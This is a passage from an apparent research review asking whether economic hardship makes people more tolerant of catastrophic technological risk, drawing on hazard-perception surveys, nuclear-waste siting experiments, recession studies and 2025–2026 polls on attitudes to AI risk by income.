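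Other studies offer little support for a strong link with hardship. The University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* describes a 2015 cross-national survey in which 48 percent of respondents agreed that the world's future looked grim, so people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. In the same survey, 36 percent agreed that the world faced a final conflict between good and evil. The answers were similar across age, sex and other demographic groups. The researchers call the first attitude nihilism, but a parent who holds it still has reason to fear a technology that could kill their children.

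*Apocalypse now*, a study unrelated to the UC Irvine release of the same title, came closer to testing the effect of economic trouble. In the study, 142 undergraduates reported whether they believed that the world would end on December 21, 2012, the date of a supposed Mayan prophecy. They answered before and after writing about the economic crisis, the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and tensions in the Middle East. Because everyone wrote about all four, the study could not isolate the effect of the economic crisis. The students were also recalling the crisis, which is different from experiencing hardship such as losing a job.

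In *The internet's latest obsession*, the journalist Walker (2026) links a wave of online doomsday talk to financial insecurity, health care costs and a lack of savings, as well as fears about war and AI. Michael Mills, who studies people who prepare for disasters, told her that the fears are mostly a general reaction to uncertainty. He described American preppers as historically right-leaning, and said that their fears grew under Obama and Biden but subsided for some of them after Trump won in 2016. An election result can therefore change these fears even when people's incomes stay the same. Preppers who store months of food and water also want and expect to survive, so they are not fatalists.

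## How poor and declining communities have responded to other dangerous technologies

Nuclear power stations, waste stores and chemical works offer a more realistic test of whether hardship makes people tolerate danger than imaginary gambles do, because people have had to decide whether to live beside them. In American surveys, people with less power and security usually worry more about these technologies. Poorer people might still accept them more readily in exchange for jobs and money, but the evidence on this is thinner and more mixed.

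### Who sees the most danger

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk from 25 hazards, such as nuclear power, smoking and pesticides in food, on a four-point scale. White men gave lower average ratings than white women and nonwhite women for every hazard, and significantly lower ratings than nonwhite men for 20 of them. Researchers call this the "white male effect". Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress, so a biological difference between the sexes is unlikely to explain the effect.

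To identify the white men responsible for the difference in average risk ratings, Flynn and colleagues removed those with the lowest ratings, one at a time, until the average for the remaining white men matched the average for everyone else. The 246 men they removed made up 40 percent of the white men in the sample. Of these men, 43 percent had a college degree, compared with 26 percent of all other respondents, and 32 percent had a household income above $50,000, compared with 21 percent. Nearly half thought that government and industry could manage the risks of technology properly, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

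The procedure doesn't prove that there is a distinct type of fearless man, because removing the lowest scorers from any group with a lower average than another will eventually close the gap. The size of the supposed fearless group also varies between surveys. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, put it at 30 percent of white men, while the same procedure gave 48 percent in a later survey. The safer conclusion is that people who gave low risk ratings tended to be better off and more trusting than others.

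Most of these answers concern risk perception, but two questions came closer to measuring risk tolerance. Among the 246 men, 32 percent agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, compared with 21 percent of the others. Sixty-four percent of the men and 47 percent of the others agreed that future generations can take care of themselves when they face risks from today's technologies. If having little to lose were the main reason for tolerating danger, these men, who were better off, should have been less tolerant than the others.

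### Vulnerability and fear

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less danger because they run and profit from many hazardous activities, while other people have less control over these activities and gain less from them. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, tested part of this idea with a survey of 1,192 Americans in 1997 and 1998. They built a vulnerability index, scored from 1 to 4, from six questions about discrimination, health, medical care, control over health risks, the feeling that one's world is falling apart, and whether "people like me" benefit from economic growth.

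| Group | Often feel discriminated against | World feels like it is falling apart | People like me aren't benefiting from growth | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 18% | 7% | 29% | 1.96 |
| White women | 21% | 12% | 41% | 2.05 |
| Nonwhite men | 49% | 23% | 44% | 2.24 |
| Nonwhite women | 51% | 22% | 55% | 2.30 |

This index is the closest thing to a measure of economic despair in hazard research, although it also covers health and discrimination. A rise of one standard deviation in vulnerability was associated with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in perceived risk, holding income, education, race, sex, politics and several other factors constant. The equivalent figure for income was −0.01. Two people on the same low wage might therefore see hazards differently if only one of them felt shut out of the country's prosperity.

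The survey's 19 hazards included an asteroid strike, which could cause a global catastrophe. Respondents as a whole rated it among the three least risky, along with vaccines and mobile phones. Satterfield and colleagues compared people who felt vulnerable and believed that minority communities bear an unfair share of pollution with people who scored low on both counts. Except for motor vehicles and multiple sexual partners, the first group rated every hazard at least 0.37 points higher, including asteroids. Because no company or government is to blame for an asteroid, this difference suggests that vulnerable people may be more afraid of danger in general as well as more suspicious of polluters. But respondents only rated the risk and did not say how much of it they would accept.

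White men who scored high on both counts rated hazards much as women and nonwhite men did. There were only 34 of them, and Satterfield and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

The link between vulnerability and fear is partly circular. Someone who thinks that chemicals are poisoning the neighbourhood will naturally say they have little control over risks to their health, which raises their vulnerability score. Some of the fear may also be an accurate report of local conditions. In the survey by Flynn and colleagues, 45 percent of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65 percent of nonwhite respondents. A poor family may well live closer to a refinery than a rich one does, but both face the same risk of human extinction, so these local differences give no reason to expect poorer people to be more afraid of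 an AI catastrophe.

Under the earlier rule, a person opposes slowing a technology when *B* > *p* × *L*. Vulnerable people seem to assign a higher *p*, and those who think growth passes them by should also expect a smaller *B*. Both differences would make them less willing to go ahead with the technology, unless hardship also reduced *L* enough to outweigh them.

### Dismissing danger to protect status

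Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues instead that people reject claims of danger that threaten their group's standing. A plant manager who takes pride in industry may hear a warning about the plant's emissions as an attack on the work that earns him respect. On this view, many white men's calm about risk is a defence of their status. Kahan, Braman and colleagues called this motive "cultural status anxiety" in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005) and renamed it "identity-protective cognition" in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007).

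They surveyed 1,844 American adults in 2004 and placed them on two scales. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical. Hierarchical people are more comfortable with differences in rank and fixed social roles. The other ran from solidaristic to individualistic. Individualists expect people to look after themselves. The table gives average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. Higher numbers mean greater concern.

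| Outlook | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and individualistic | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Hierarchical and solidaristic | 2.80 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Egalitarian and individualistic | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Egalitarian and solidaristic | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

Among people who were both egalitarian and solidaristic, white men and Black men did not differ significantly. The gap was widest among hierarchical individualists, who made up 49 percent of the white men but 8 percent of the Black men. Kahan and colleagues argue that hierarchical white men have the most to lose when critics call industry dangerous, because in a hierarchical outlook, public roles in commerce and government belong to men.

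Their figures suggest that the different mix of outlooks accounts for roughly half of the racial gap. Average concern was 2.83 among white men and 3.33 among Black men. If white men had the same mix of outlooks as Black men, but kept their own level of concern within each outlook, their average would be about 3.09. The rest of the gap exists because white men were less concerned than Black men who shared their outlook, especially at the hierarchical end. Kahan's theory can explain this through social roles, but so can the vulnerability account, since a Black man with traditional views may still feel less protected than a white man with the same views. The comparison at the hierarchical end is also fragile because it includes only about 12 of the 153 Black men (8 percent).

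The two explanations make different predictions about people in decline. For example, a machinist who has always believed that industry made the country great might lose his job after 30 years. If vulnerability drives his views, he should now see more danger in technology than before, but if identity does, he may defend industry more fiercely because it is the last source of his pride. Kahan and colleagues did not test this, since they measured people's outlook and not whether anyone had lost status. They use "status anxiety" to describe a conflict between groups and do not claim that individuals feel anxious. Income again made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.01.

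People could dismiss the danger of AI to protect an identity, but only if AI supports that identity. A coal miner's standing in his town may depend on coal, but a laid-off miner is unlikely to get much standing from the AI industry. An engineer or investor in that industry might.

### Poor towns and dangerous neighbours

Hazardous sites are often in poor places, but their location is weak evidence of what their neighbours wanted. Owners may have put a chemical works in a poor town because they expected little resistance there, or poor families may have moved in later because housing near the works was cheap. Many Americans suspect the first. In the survey by Satterfield and colleagues, 54 percent of white men and 76 percent of nonwhite men agreed that economic pressure forces minority communities to accept more industrial pollution.

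A better test would compare how people of different incomes in the same place feel about a site. *Where to put nuclear waste?* (2012) describes such a survey by Matti Kojo, Mika Kari and Tapio Litmanen in Eurajoki, a Finnish municipality that had agreed to host a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel. Affluent men were more often positive about the location than women or disadvantaged people. The little-to-lose argument implies the opposite, though the affluent men may have been more likely to benefit. Eurajoki already had two reactors and a third under construction, so many residents worked in the nuclear industry or had friends or relatives who did, and jobs at a nuclear plant tend to pay well.

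Researchers disagree about how to describe such places. The term "nuclear oasis" emphasises a town's dependence on the industry, while "industry awareness" emphasises its familiarity with nuclear work and sense of responsibility for the waste. Kojo and colleagues think the second term overlooks economic dependence. Both descriptions could fit the same household, since a reactor technician may understand the risks well and also know that no other local employer would pay as much.

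A woman in Östhammar, Sweden, gave another reason for consenting to a waste vault. WYSO (2011) reported that the municipality had negotiated about $80 million in development money, to be paid if the authorities approved the vault, but she explained her change of mind by saying that she couldn't pretend the fuel wasn't there already. For her, refusing the vault would have removed only part of the danger. In the terms used for fatalism, her *e* was low for a practical reason, not from despair.

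Money may also divide a poor community. When a company drills for shale gas, a farmer who owns the mineral rights can collect royalties, while a nearby tenant gets the lorries and the noise. Researchers could not tell from average local income or unemployment which of them supports the drilling. Like the warehouse worker in the extension of Jones's model, the tenant has a reason to refuse a gamble whose rewards go to someone else.

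### The Swiss experiment with compensation

In the best-known test, offering residents money made them less willing to accept a nuclear waste repository. If hardship led people to consent, the offer should have made them more willing. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration as a site. They published the results in 1997, and Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) summarises them.

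The interviewers first asked 305 people whether they would accept the waste repository, without mentioning payment, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they asked the same question with compensation of $2,175 to $6,525 a year for every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The amount made no difference. The interviewers raised their offers to people who had refused, going as high as $8,700, but only one person changed their mind. A second survey, of 206 residents, found a smaller fall, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

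Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained this as "crowding out", in which payment weakens people's willingness to do something out of civic duty. A villager may agree to store the waste because the country has to put it somewhere, but feel no such duty once offered money. Alternatively, a large payment may make people suspect a large danger. Someone desperate for money might ignore the insult to their civic pride, but would still have reason to worry if the payment meant that the site was unsafe.

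After the survey, Wolfenschiessen voted in favour of the project, but voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002. The village's yes vote shows that answers to a hypothetical offer may not predict how people will vote.

Later experiments produced conflicting results on whether compensation increases support. *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, by Simora, Frondel and Vance, reports a large randomised experiment in Germany. Offering payments to the community had no effect on support for new power lines, and offering payments to individuals reduced it. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), reports a randomised choice experiment in which incentives were more promising. The prospect of a nearby repository made people less favourable to nuclear power, which the paper attributes partly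 to free-riding, or wanting the electricity without the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free-riding, and the researchers concluded that combining incentives with a local referendum could overcome opposition. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* describes a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin residents that also suggested incentives might raise support, although Frey and his co-authors later drew the opposite conclusion from the Wisconsin evidence.

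These experiments varied the money offered but not how much people needed it. A household facing eviction may be unable to refuse $2,000 a year on principle, as a comfortable household can. The Swiss result shows that money doesn't reliably buy a whole community's consent. It doesn't show whether the most desperate residents would take the payment, or whether they would still think the site dangerous when they took it.

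### Recessions and slow dangers

Recessions offer a different test, because they make many people poorer at about the same time. Climate change is a useful danger to study during them, since its worst effects are less immediate than people's money problems. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In surveys, they were also less likely to believe global warming was happening and less supportive of policies against it. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the most important policy issue.

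In 2012, after examining more than thirty years of opinion data, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal also argued that economic insecurity was the most likely reason Americans' belief in climate change had declined after 2008. They found less support for explanations based on the weather, media coverage or party politics.

Both arguments rely heavily on comparing places or years. If belief in climate change falls in a state where unemployment is rising, the people who changed their minds may not be the ones who lost work. Researchers who interviewed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 found little evidence that people became less convinced of climate change, or gave climate policy a lower priority, when their own finances or the local economy got worse. Changes in belief followed changes in political cues. With only two rounds of interviews, the study could have missed a short-lived effect,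 but it is stronger evidence about how hardship affects individuals than a comparison of states is.

Environmental concern also did not decline as expected in the 2020 recession. Resources for the Future (2020), an American research institute, reported that the group of people who care deeply about climate change had grown despite the pandemic. Climate Advocacy Lab quotes the survey's conclusion that nearly every measure of concern had risen since 2018, so environmental concern did not seem to be a "luxury good" that people give up when money is short. But the recession was brief and the American government sent large payments to households, so it is a weak test of lasting hardship.

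It seems most likely that a downturn can distract people from a slow danger without making them willing to accept it. Someone who has just lost a job may stop searching for news about the climate and still want the government to act. In Kahn and Kotchen's study, belief in climate change and support for climate policy also fell. Distraction would explain those declines less easily, but the panel casts doubt on whether personal hardship caused them.

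### How far the comparison with AI holds

The link between vulnerability and fear is the finding most likely to carry over to AI, because it appeared across very different hazards and does not depend on living near a particular site. A person who feels that growth benefits other people has reason to feel the same about AI. The lack of a clear relationship with income probably carries over too.

The siting studies are harder to apply to AI because the hazards they examine bring work to a particular place. People in Eurajoki could weigh the danger of the nuclear waste against their neighbours' wages. A town that hosts an AI data centre may get some jobs and tax revenue, and residents may fight it over noise or electricity, but the catastrophic risk comes from what the AI systems can do and hardly depends on where the computers are. For most people, AI may bring no local job and could threaten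 the one they have.

People in Eurajoki had also lived beside reactors for decades and could judge the industry partly by its record. Nobody can judge the risk of an AI catastrophe that way. Many people use AI every day, which may make the technology feel safe, but a chatbot's helpful answers are very weak evidence of whether a much more capable system would escape human control.

The largest difference is in who bears the harm and who can refuse it. Wolfenschiessen could vote on its repository, and a no vote would have kept the waste out of the village, so *e* in the earlier formula was close to 1. A town that votes against AI barely changes the worldwide danger, so its residents might take the jobs even if they feared the technology as much as everyone else. Their yes vote would be weak evidence that they tolerate the risk of extinction. It would also expose people who had no vote and received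 no payment. An accident at a waste store could also spread beyond the village, which is one reason the canton had a say, but it would leave most of the world unharmed. An AI catastrophe would leave nobody outside its reach to compensate the victims.

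## What surveys show about income, insecurity and attitudes to AI risk

Polls on AI measure attitudes to the technology itself, unlike the research on gambles, rumours and nuclear waste. They give little support to the idea that hardship makes people tolerate AI's dangers. Poorer Americans expect less good from AI than richer Americans do and are about as concerned about it. But most poll questions measure whether people see a danger or want rules, and very few come close to measuring how much danger people would accept.

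### The overall picture in late 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In an early May YouGov poll, the figures were 71 percent and 2 percent. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 1 percent saying "too slowly".

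In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

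The 73 percent who are concerned about human survival are only a loose measure of risk perception. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three may both be "somewhat concerned". In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

### How many people want to race ahead

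The share who say "too slowly" is only a rough guide to how many people want faster progress whatever the danger. Someone who wants AI to advance as quickly as possible may think it already does, and answer "about right". Someone who has never thought about the matter may also give that answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 27 percent did, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that when "not sure" was an option in February 2026, 16 percent chose it and only 19 percent said the pace was about right.

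More people favour speed when the question includes a reason for it. In a December 2025 poll by Fox News, two in ten voters chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China over a careful approach. By comparison, in the poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, only 6 percent said the use of AI was moving too slowly. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports another result from Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 14 percent prioritised staying at the forefront of innovation and 81 percent prioritised safety.

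| Answer in favour of speed | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too slowly | Pew Research Center | 2% |
| AI is moving too slowly | YouGov, early May | 2% |
| The use of AI is moving too slowly | Fox News | 6% |
| AI is developing too slowly | AP-NORC | 8% |
| Opposes safety standards that may slow AI down | Quinnipiac University Poll | 9% |
| Staying at the forefront matters more than safety | Quinnipiac | 14% |
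| Prefers rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News | About 20% |

The wording also affects which people favour speed. In the Fox News polls, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than voters under 30 to say that AI was moving too quickly, but also more likely to support forging ahead when the alternative was falling behind China. None of these questions includes the odds of a catastrophe, so a person may choose speed because they see no danger, like the electrician who thinks extinction is science fiction.

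### What changes with income

The most detailed breakdown by income comes from the March edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone. The table combines respondents who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Answer | Household income under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
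| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 26% | 38% | 37% | 52% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 54% | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 79% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Not concerned about AI at all | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 74% | 77% | 75% |
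| Would take a job with an AI program as direct supervisor | 20% | 11% | 12% | 13% |

People in the richest households were twice as likely as those in the poorest to expect more good than harm from AI, but concern and demand for regulation hardly varied with income. If one respondent in ten belonged to the top bracket, the margin of error for that group would be about 10 percentage points, so the gap in expected benefits is real but the small differences in concern may be chance. Rich households may also be becoming less optimistic. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 60 percent of them expected more good than harm, although sampling error could explain the drop since then.

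A longer life was one of the main benefits of AI in the models of Jones and Bostrom. But more than half of the poorest group expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, so those people had no reason to accept a risk of extinction for the sake of a cure.

The poorest group looked more tolerant on only one of these questions. One in five would take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule, compared with about one in eight people in richer households. People who badly need work may accept an arrangement that others would refuse, so this result is weak evidence about whether they would accept a danger to everyone.

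Adults without a four-year degree were more likely than graduates to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life (58 percent against 51). But graduates were more likely to be concerned about AI (86 percent against 77) and to think the government was doing too little to regulate it (80 percent against 71).

These American results support the rival hypothesis, that hardship makes people more afraid, less strongly than the hazard surveys did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* provides stronger evidence for it from a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned about the negative effects of AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and "concerned about AI" may be too vague to reveal a difference. Neither found that poorer people were clearly less worried.

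In the United States, views on AI differ more by party than by income. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, a gap of 29 points, while the four income groups were within 3 points of one another. The political gap also seems to be growing. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious in September 2026.

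Attitudes to AI also don't fully repeat the "white male effect" from earlier hazard surveys, in which women and nonwhite respondents generally saw more danger in other technologies. In the Fox News poll on the pace of AI, women were more likely than men to say that it was moving too quickly, but white voters were more likely to say so than nonwhite voters.

Averages by income may also hide an effect of despair, since the under-$50,000 group could include both a medical student with good prospects and a man who has given up looking for work.

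### Insecurity about work

Questions about work come closer to measuring insecurity. In YouGov's early May poll, 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 47 percent of people with higher incomes. Among people who were very worried, 74 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48 percent of those somewhat or slightly worried and 35 percent of those not worried at all.

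People who feel threatened by AI tend to expect harm from it. This counts against the idea that insecure people mostly see AI as a promising gamble, although a pessimist could still be indifferent to the outcome or hope for upheaval. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already dislike AI may be quicker to believe it will take their jobs.

People who worry less about losing their jobs to AI can still expect more harm from it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 32 percent of white-collar workers and 22 percent of blue-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. But 59 percent of blue-collar workers expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 50 percent of white-collar workers. Workers who feel safe from being replaced may still see no benefit to themselves in AI. Only 18 percent of blue-collar workers used AI in their jobs,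 compared with 49 percent of white-collar workers.

Averages for such broad groups also miss the people most at risk. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. His job is blue-collar, like the plumber's, but his position is quite different.

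Young adults are a partial exception to the link between insecurity and opposition to AI. In the YouGov poll, 60 percent of people under 30 were worried about the jobs they relied on, a larger share than in the public as a whole. But they were less likely than people aged 65 and over to say that AI was moving too fast (64 percent compared with 79 percent). They were also more hopeful, with 45 percent thinking it at least somewhat likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. Young people may fear for their jobs now and still expect to share in those gains over a long career, which people near retirement have little time to do.

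### Who expects to gain

Richer people are more likely to expect a personal benefit from AI. In an August 2026 survey by Groundwork and the polling company Ipsos, 40 percent of people earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning less than $50,000. The communications firm Edelman found in 2025 that 54 percent of low-income and 31 percent of high-income respondents expected people like them to be left behind.

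These expectations fit people's present experience, since workers in richer households are more likely to have seen AI help with their work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 62 percent of workers in households with incomes above $200,000 used AI to help them do their jobs, compared with 11 percent in households with incomes below $50,000.

Most people at every income level doubt that AI's economic gains will be widely shared. In the YouGov poll, 64 percent thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of that group, 69 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, while 55 percent of those who thought such gains likely were optimistic. In Quinnipiac's March poll, no more than 8 percent of any income group believed that the people leading AI development represented their interests.

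*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers an explanation of the survey results that combines hardship with grievance. It suggests that well-off people tend to trust institutions because the system works for them, and may see AI as part of that system. People who feel the system has failed them may distrust AI because they also see it as part of the system. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it against others, such as that poorer people are less likely to use AI at work.

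In terms of the earlier formula, poorer people seem to expect a smaller benefit *B*, and there is no sign in these polls that they consider the danger *p* much smaller. The little-to-lose argument therefore holds only if they count the loss *L* as so much smaller than richer people do that this outweighs their lower expectations of gain. The same was true for the warehouse worker in the extension of Jones's model. The polls do not measure *L*.

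### An experiment in seven countries

In an ordinary poll, people can ask for safety without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers can then work out how much each feature affects the choice. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

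Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

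Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones, but each of these effects was only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was similar across the workplace, policing and warfare.

The 12-point figure understates how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same objective. For the remaining pairs, the result implies that people chose safety about 60 percent of the time and innovation about 40 percent. That lead is still much narrower than the 81 to 14 in Quinnipiac's September poll, but Quinnipiac asked only Americans, and its respondents did not have to weigh safety against any other feature of a law. Inattention does not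 seem to explain the difference. About 39 percent of people in the experiment failed a demanding attention check, but the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

Safety was most popular in Britain, Germany and the United States, somewhat less popular in Brazil and South Africa, and least popular in India and China, and the preference in China was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth from technology. This fits Jones's expectation that people in poor countries should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, but seven countries are too few to test it, and they differ in much more than income.

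Social position had the opposite association. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had high incomes and held professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who met none of these criteria. Giving a proposal a safety objective instead of an innovation objective raised its chances of being chosen by 8.5 percentage points less among elites than among non-elites. If the effect among non-elites was close to the overall 12 points, it was about 3.5 points among elites, who would have chosen safety about 53 percent of the time. Elites, who had the most to lose, seem to have cared less about safety, much like the well-off white men who gave low risk ratings in American hazard surveys.

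Some of this gap between elites and others may reflect differences between countries. India and China supplied 29 percent of the sample but, according to the published breakdown, almost half of the high-income respondents. The elite group therefore probably included many people from the two countries where safety was least popular. Lundgren and Tallberg also describe the comparison as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

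The preregistered tests of people's expectations point in a similar direction. In all three areas, including the workplace, people who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than people who expected it to affect them well. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable also preferred safety more strongly. These results suggest that if insecurity makes people expect harm, it should increase the demand for safety.

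### Why support for regulation can rise with income

In the same survey, people with higher incomes agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, even though elites were less drawn to safety. The average answer on regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Both can be true because wanting regulation is different from wanting regulation to put safety first. The owner of a software company may strongly agree that AI needs rules, since clear rules establish what she can sell and reassure her customers. But if she has to choose between two sets of rules, she may pick the one that promotes innovation. Both proposals in every pair were regulations, so the experiment could not show whether respondents wanted regulation at all.

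Lower average agreement among low-income respondents may also come from a larger share of them having no firm opinion. If 30 out of 100 low-income respondents choose the midpoint, 4, and the other 70 choose 6, their average is 5.4. If only 10 out of 100 high-income respondents choose the midpoint and the rest choose 6, their average is 5.8, even though the people with an opinion are equally convinced in both groups. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI, which is consistent with this explanation.

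The two results also come from different comparisons. The analysis of regulation compared people in the same country who had similar education, knowledge of AI and perceptions of its risk. If poorer people see more risk, as the five-country survey suggests, that analysis leaves out the effect of one of their main reasons for wanting rules. The comparison of elites with other people did not adjust for these factors. Quinnipiac's American figures, also unadjusted, show almost no relationship between income and demand for more regulation.

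None of these questions isolates one of the four attitudes that can lie behind opposition to slowing AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk measures risk perception. The question about regulation mixes risk perception with confidence in rules. The choice between safety and innovation comes closest to measuring risk tolerance, because respondents must trade one for the other, but it mentions only "AI harms" and gives no odds. An indifferent person would ignore the objective and choose based on the other features, while a person who wanted disruption might avoid safety. A group's weak preference for safety could come from any of these attitudes, or from seeing little danger.

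Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how satisfied they were economically, which is closer to despair than income is. Comparing the choices of satisfied and dissatisfied people within each country would test the hypothesis with existing data. The sample would still miss many people in severe hardship. Only 3 percent of British respondents and 5 percent of Indian respondents had low education, and the weights that corrected for this made a few people's answers count more than 16 times as much as the average.

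### Not knowing, not caring and having other worries

It is hard to tell indifference from ignorance in a poll. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 24 percent of people in the poorest households said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 8 percent in the richest. The poorest group was also twice as likely to have no answer on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life (14 percent against 7).

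But even among respondents who knew hardly anything about AI, 70 percent were very or somewhat concerned about it and 54 percent were not excited at all. Fifteen percent were not concerned at all, a larger share than in any better-informed group. Some of them may be indifferent, while others may have no idea what AI could do.

Missing answers can also make demand for regulation look lower than it is. In the poorest households, 74 percent thought the government was doing too little, 11 percent thought it was doing enough, and 14 percent gave no answer. Among those who answered, 87 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 82 percent in the richest households. The difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that poorer people care less.

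In response to the September question about human survival, 14 percent of adults said they were not so concerned and 11 percent said they were not concerned at all. These figures put a rough limit on how common indifference could be. Many of these people probably think extinction is unlikely, so unless indifferent people often claim to be worried, only a fairly small minority would give their own extinction no weight. Quinnipiac's published summary gives this result only for the public as a whole, so it doesn't show whether lack of concern is more common among people in hardship.

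Ranking AI as a low priority is also weak evidence of indifference. In the five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, AI had become an election issue in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Voters with that preference can still choose a candidate based on food prices. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but they did not have to choose between the two.

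*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, tested which messages Americans said would make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

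This method measures only how messages rank against one another. Every time people pick the most persuasive message, they must also pick the least persuasive. Even if all 18 messages would have moved them to sign a petition, some theme would still finish last. The low score is therefore compatible with strong concern about extinction, if people find threats to jobs and children more pressing.

The paper argues that people push away messages about extinction because reminders of death frighten them and because nothing in their own lives resembles the danger, which is close to the opposite of indifference. Doubt that a petition would help could have the same effect. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, which suggests that people can respond to the thought of mass death when the cause is familiar. Extinction messages did badly in most groups, so hardship is unlikely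 to be the main reason. The study was also meant to find the best way to mobilise the public, so it tested what moves people to act rather than which risks they would accept.

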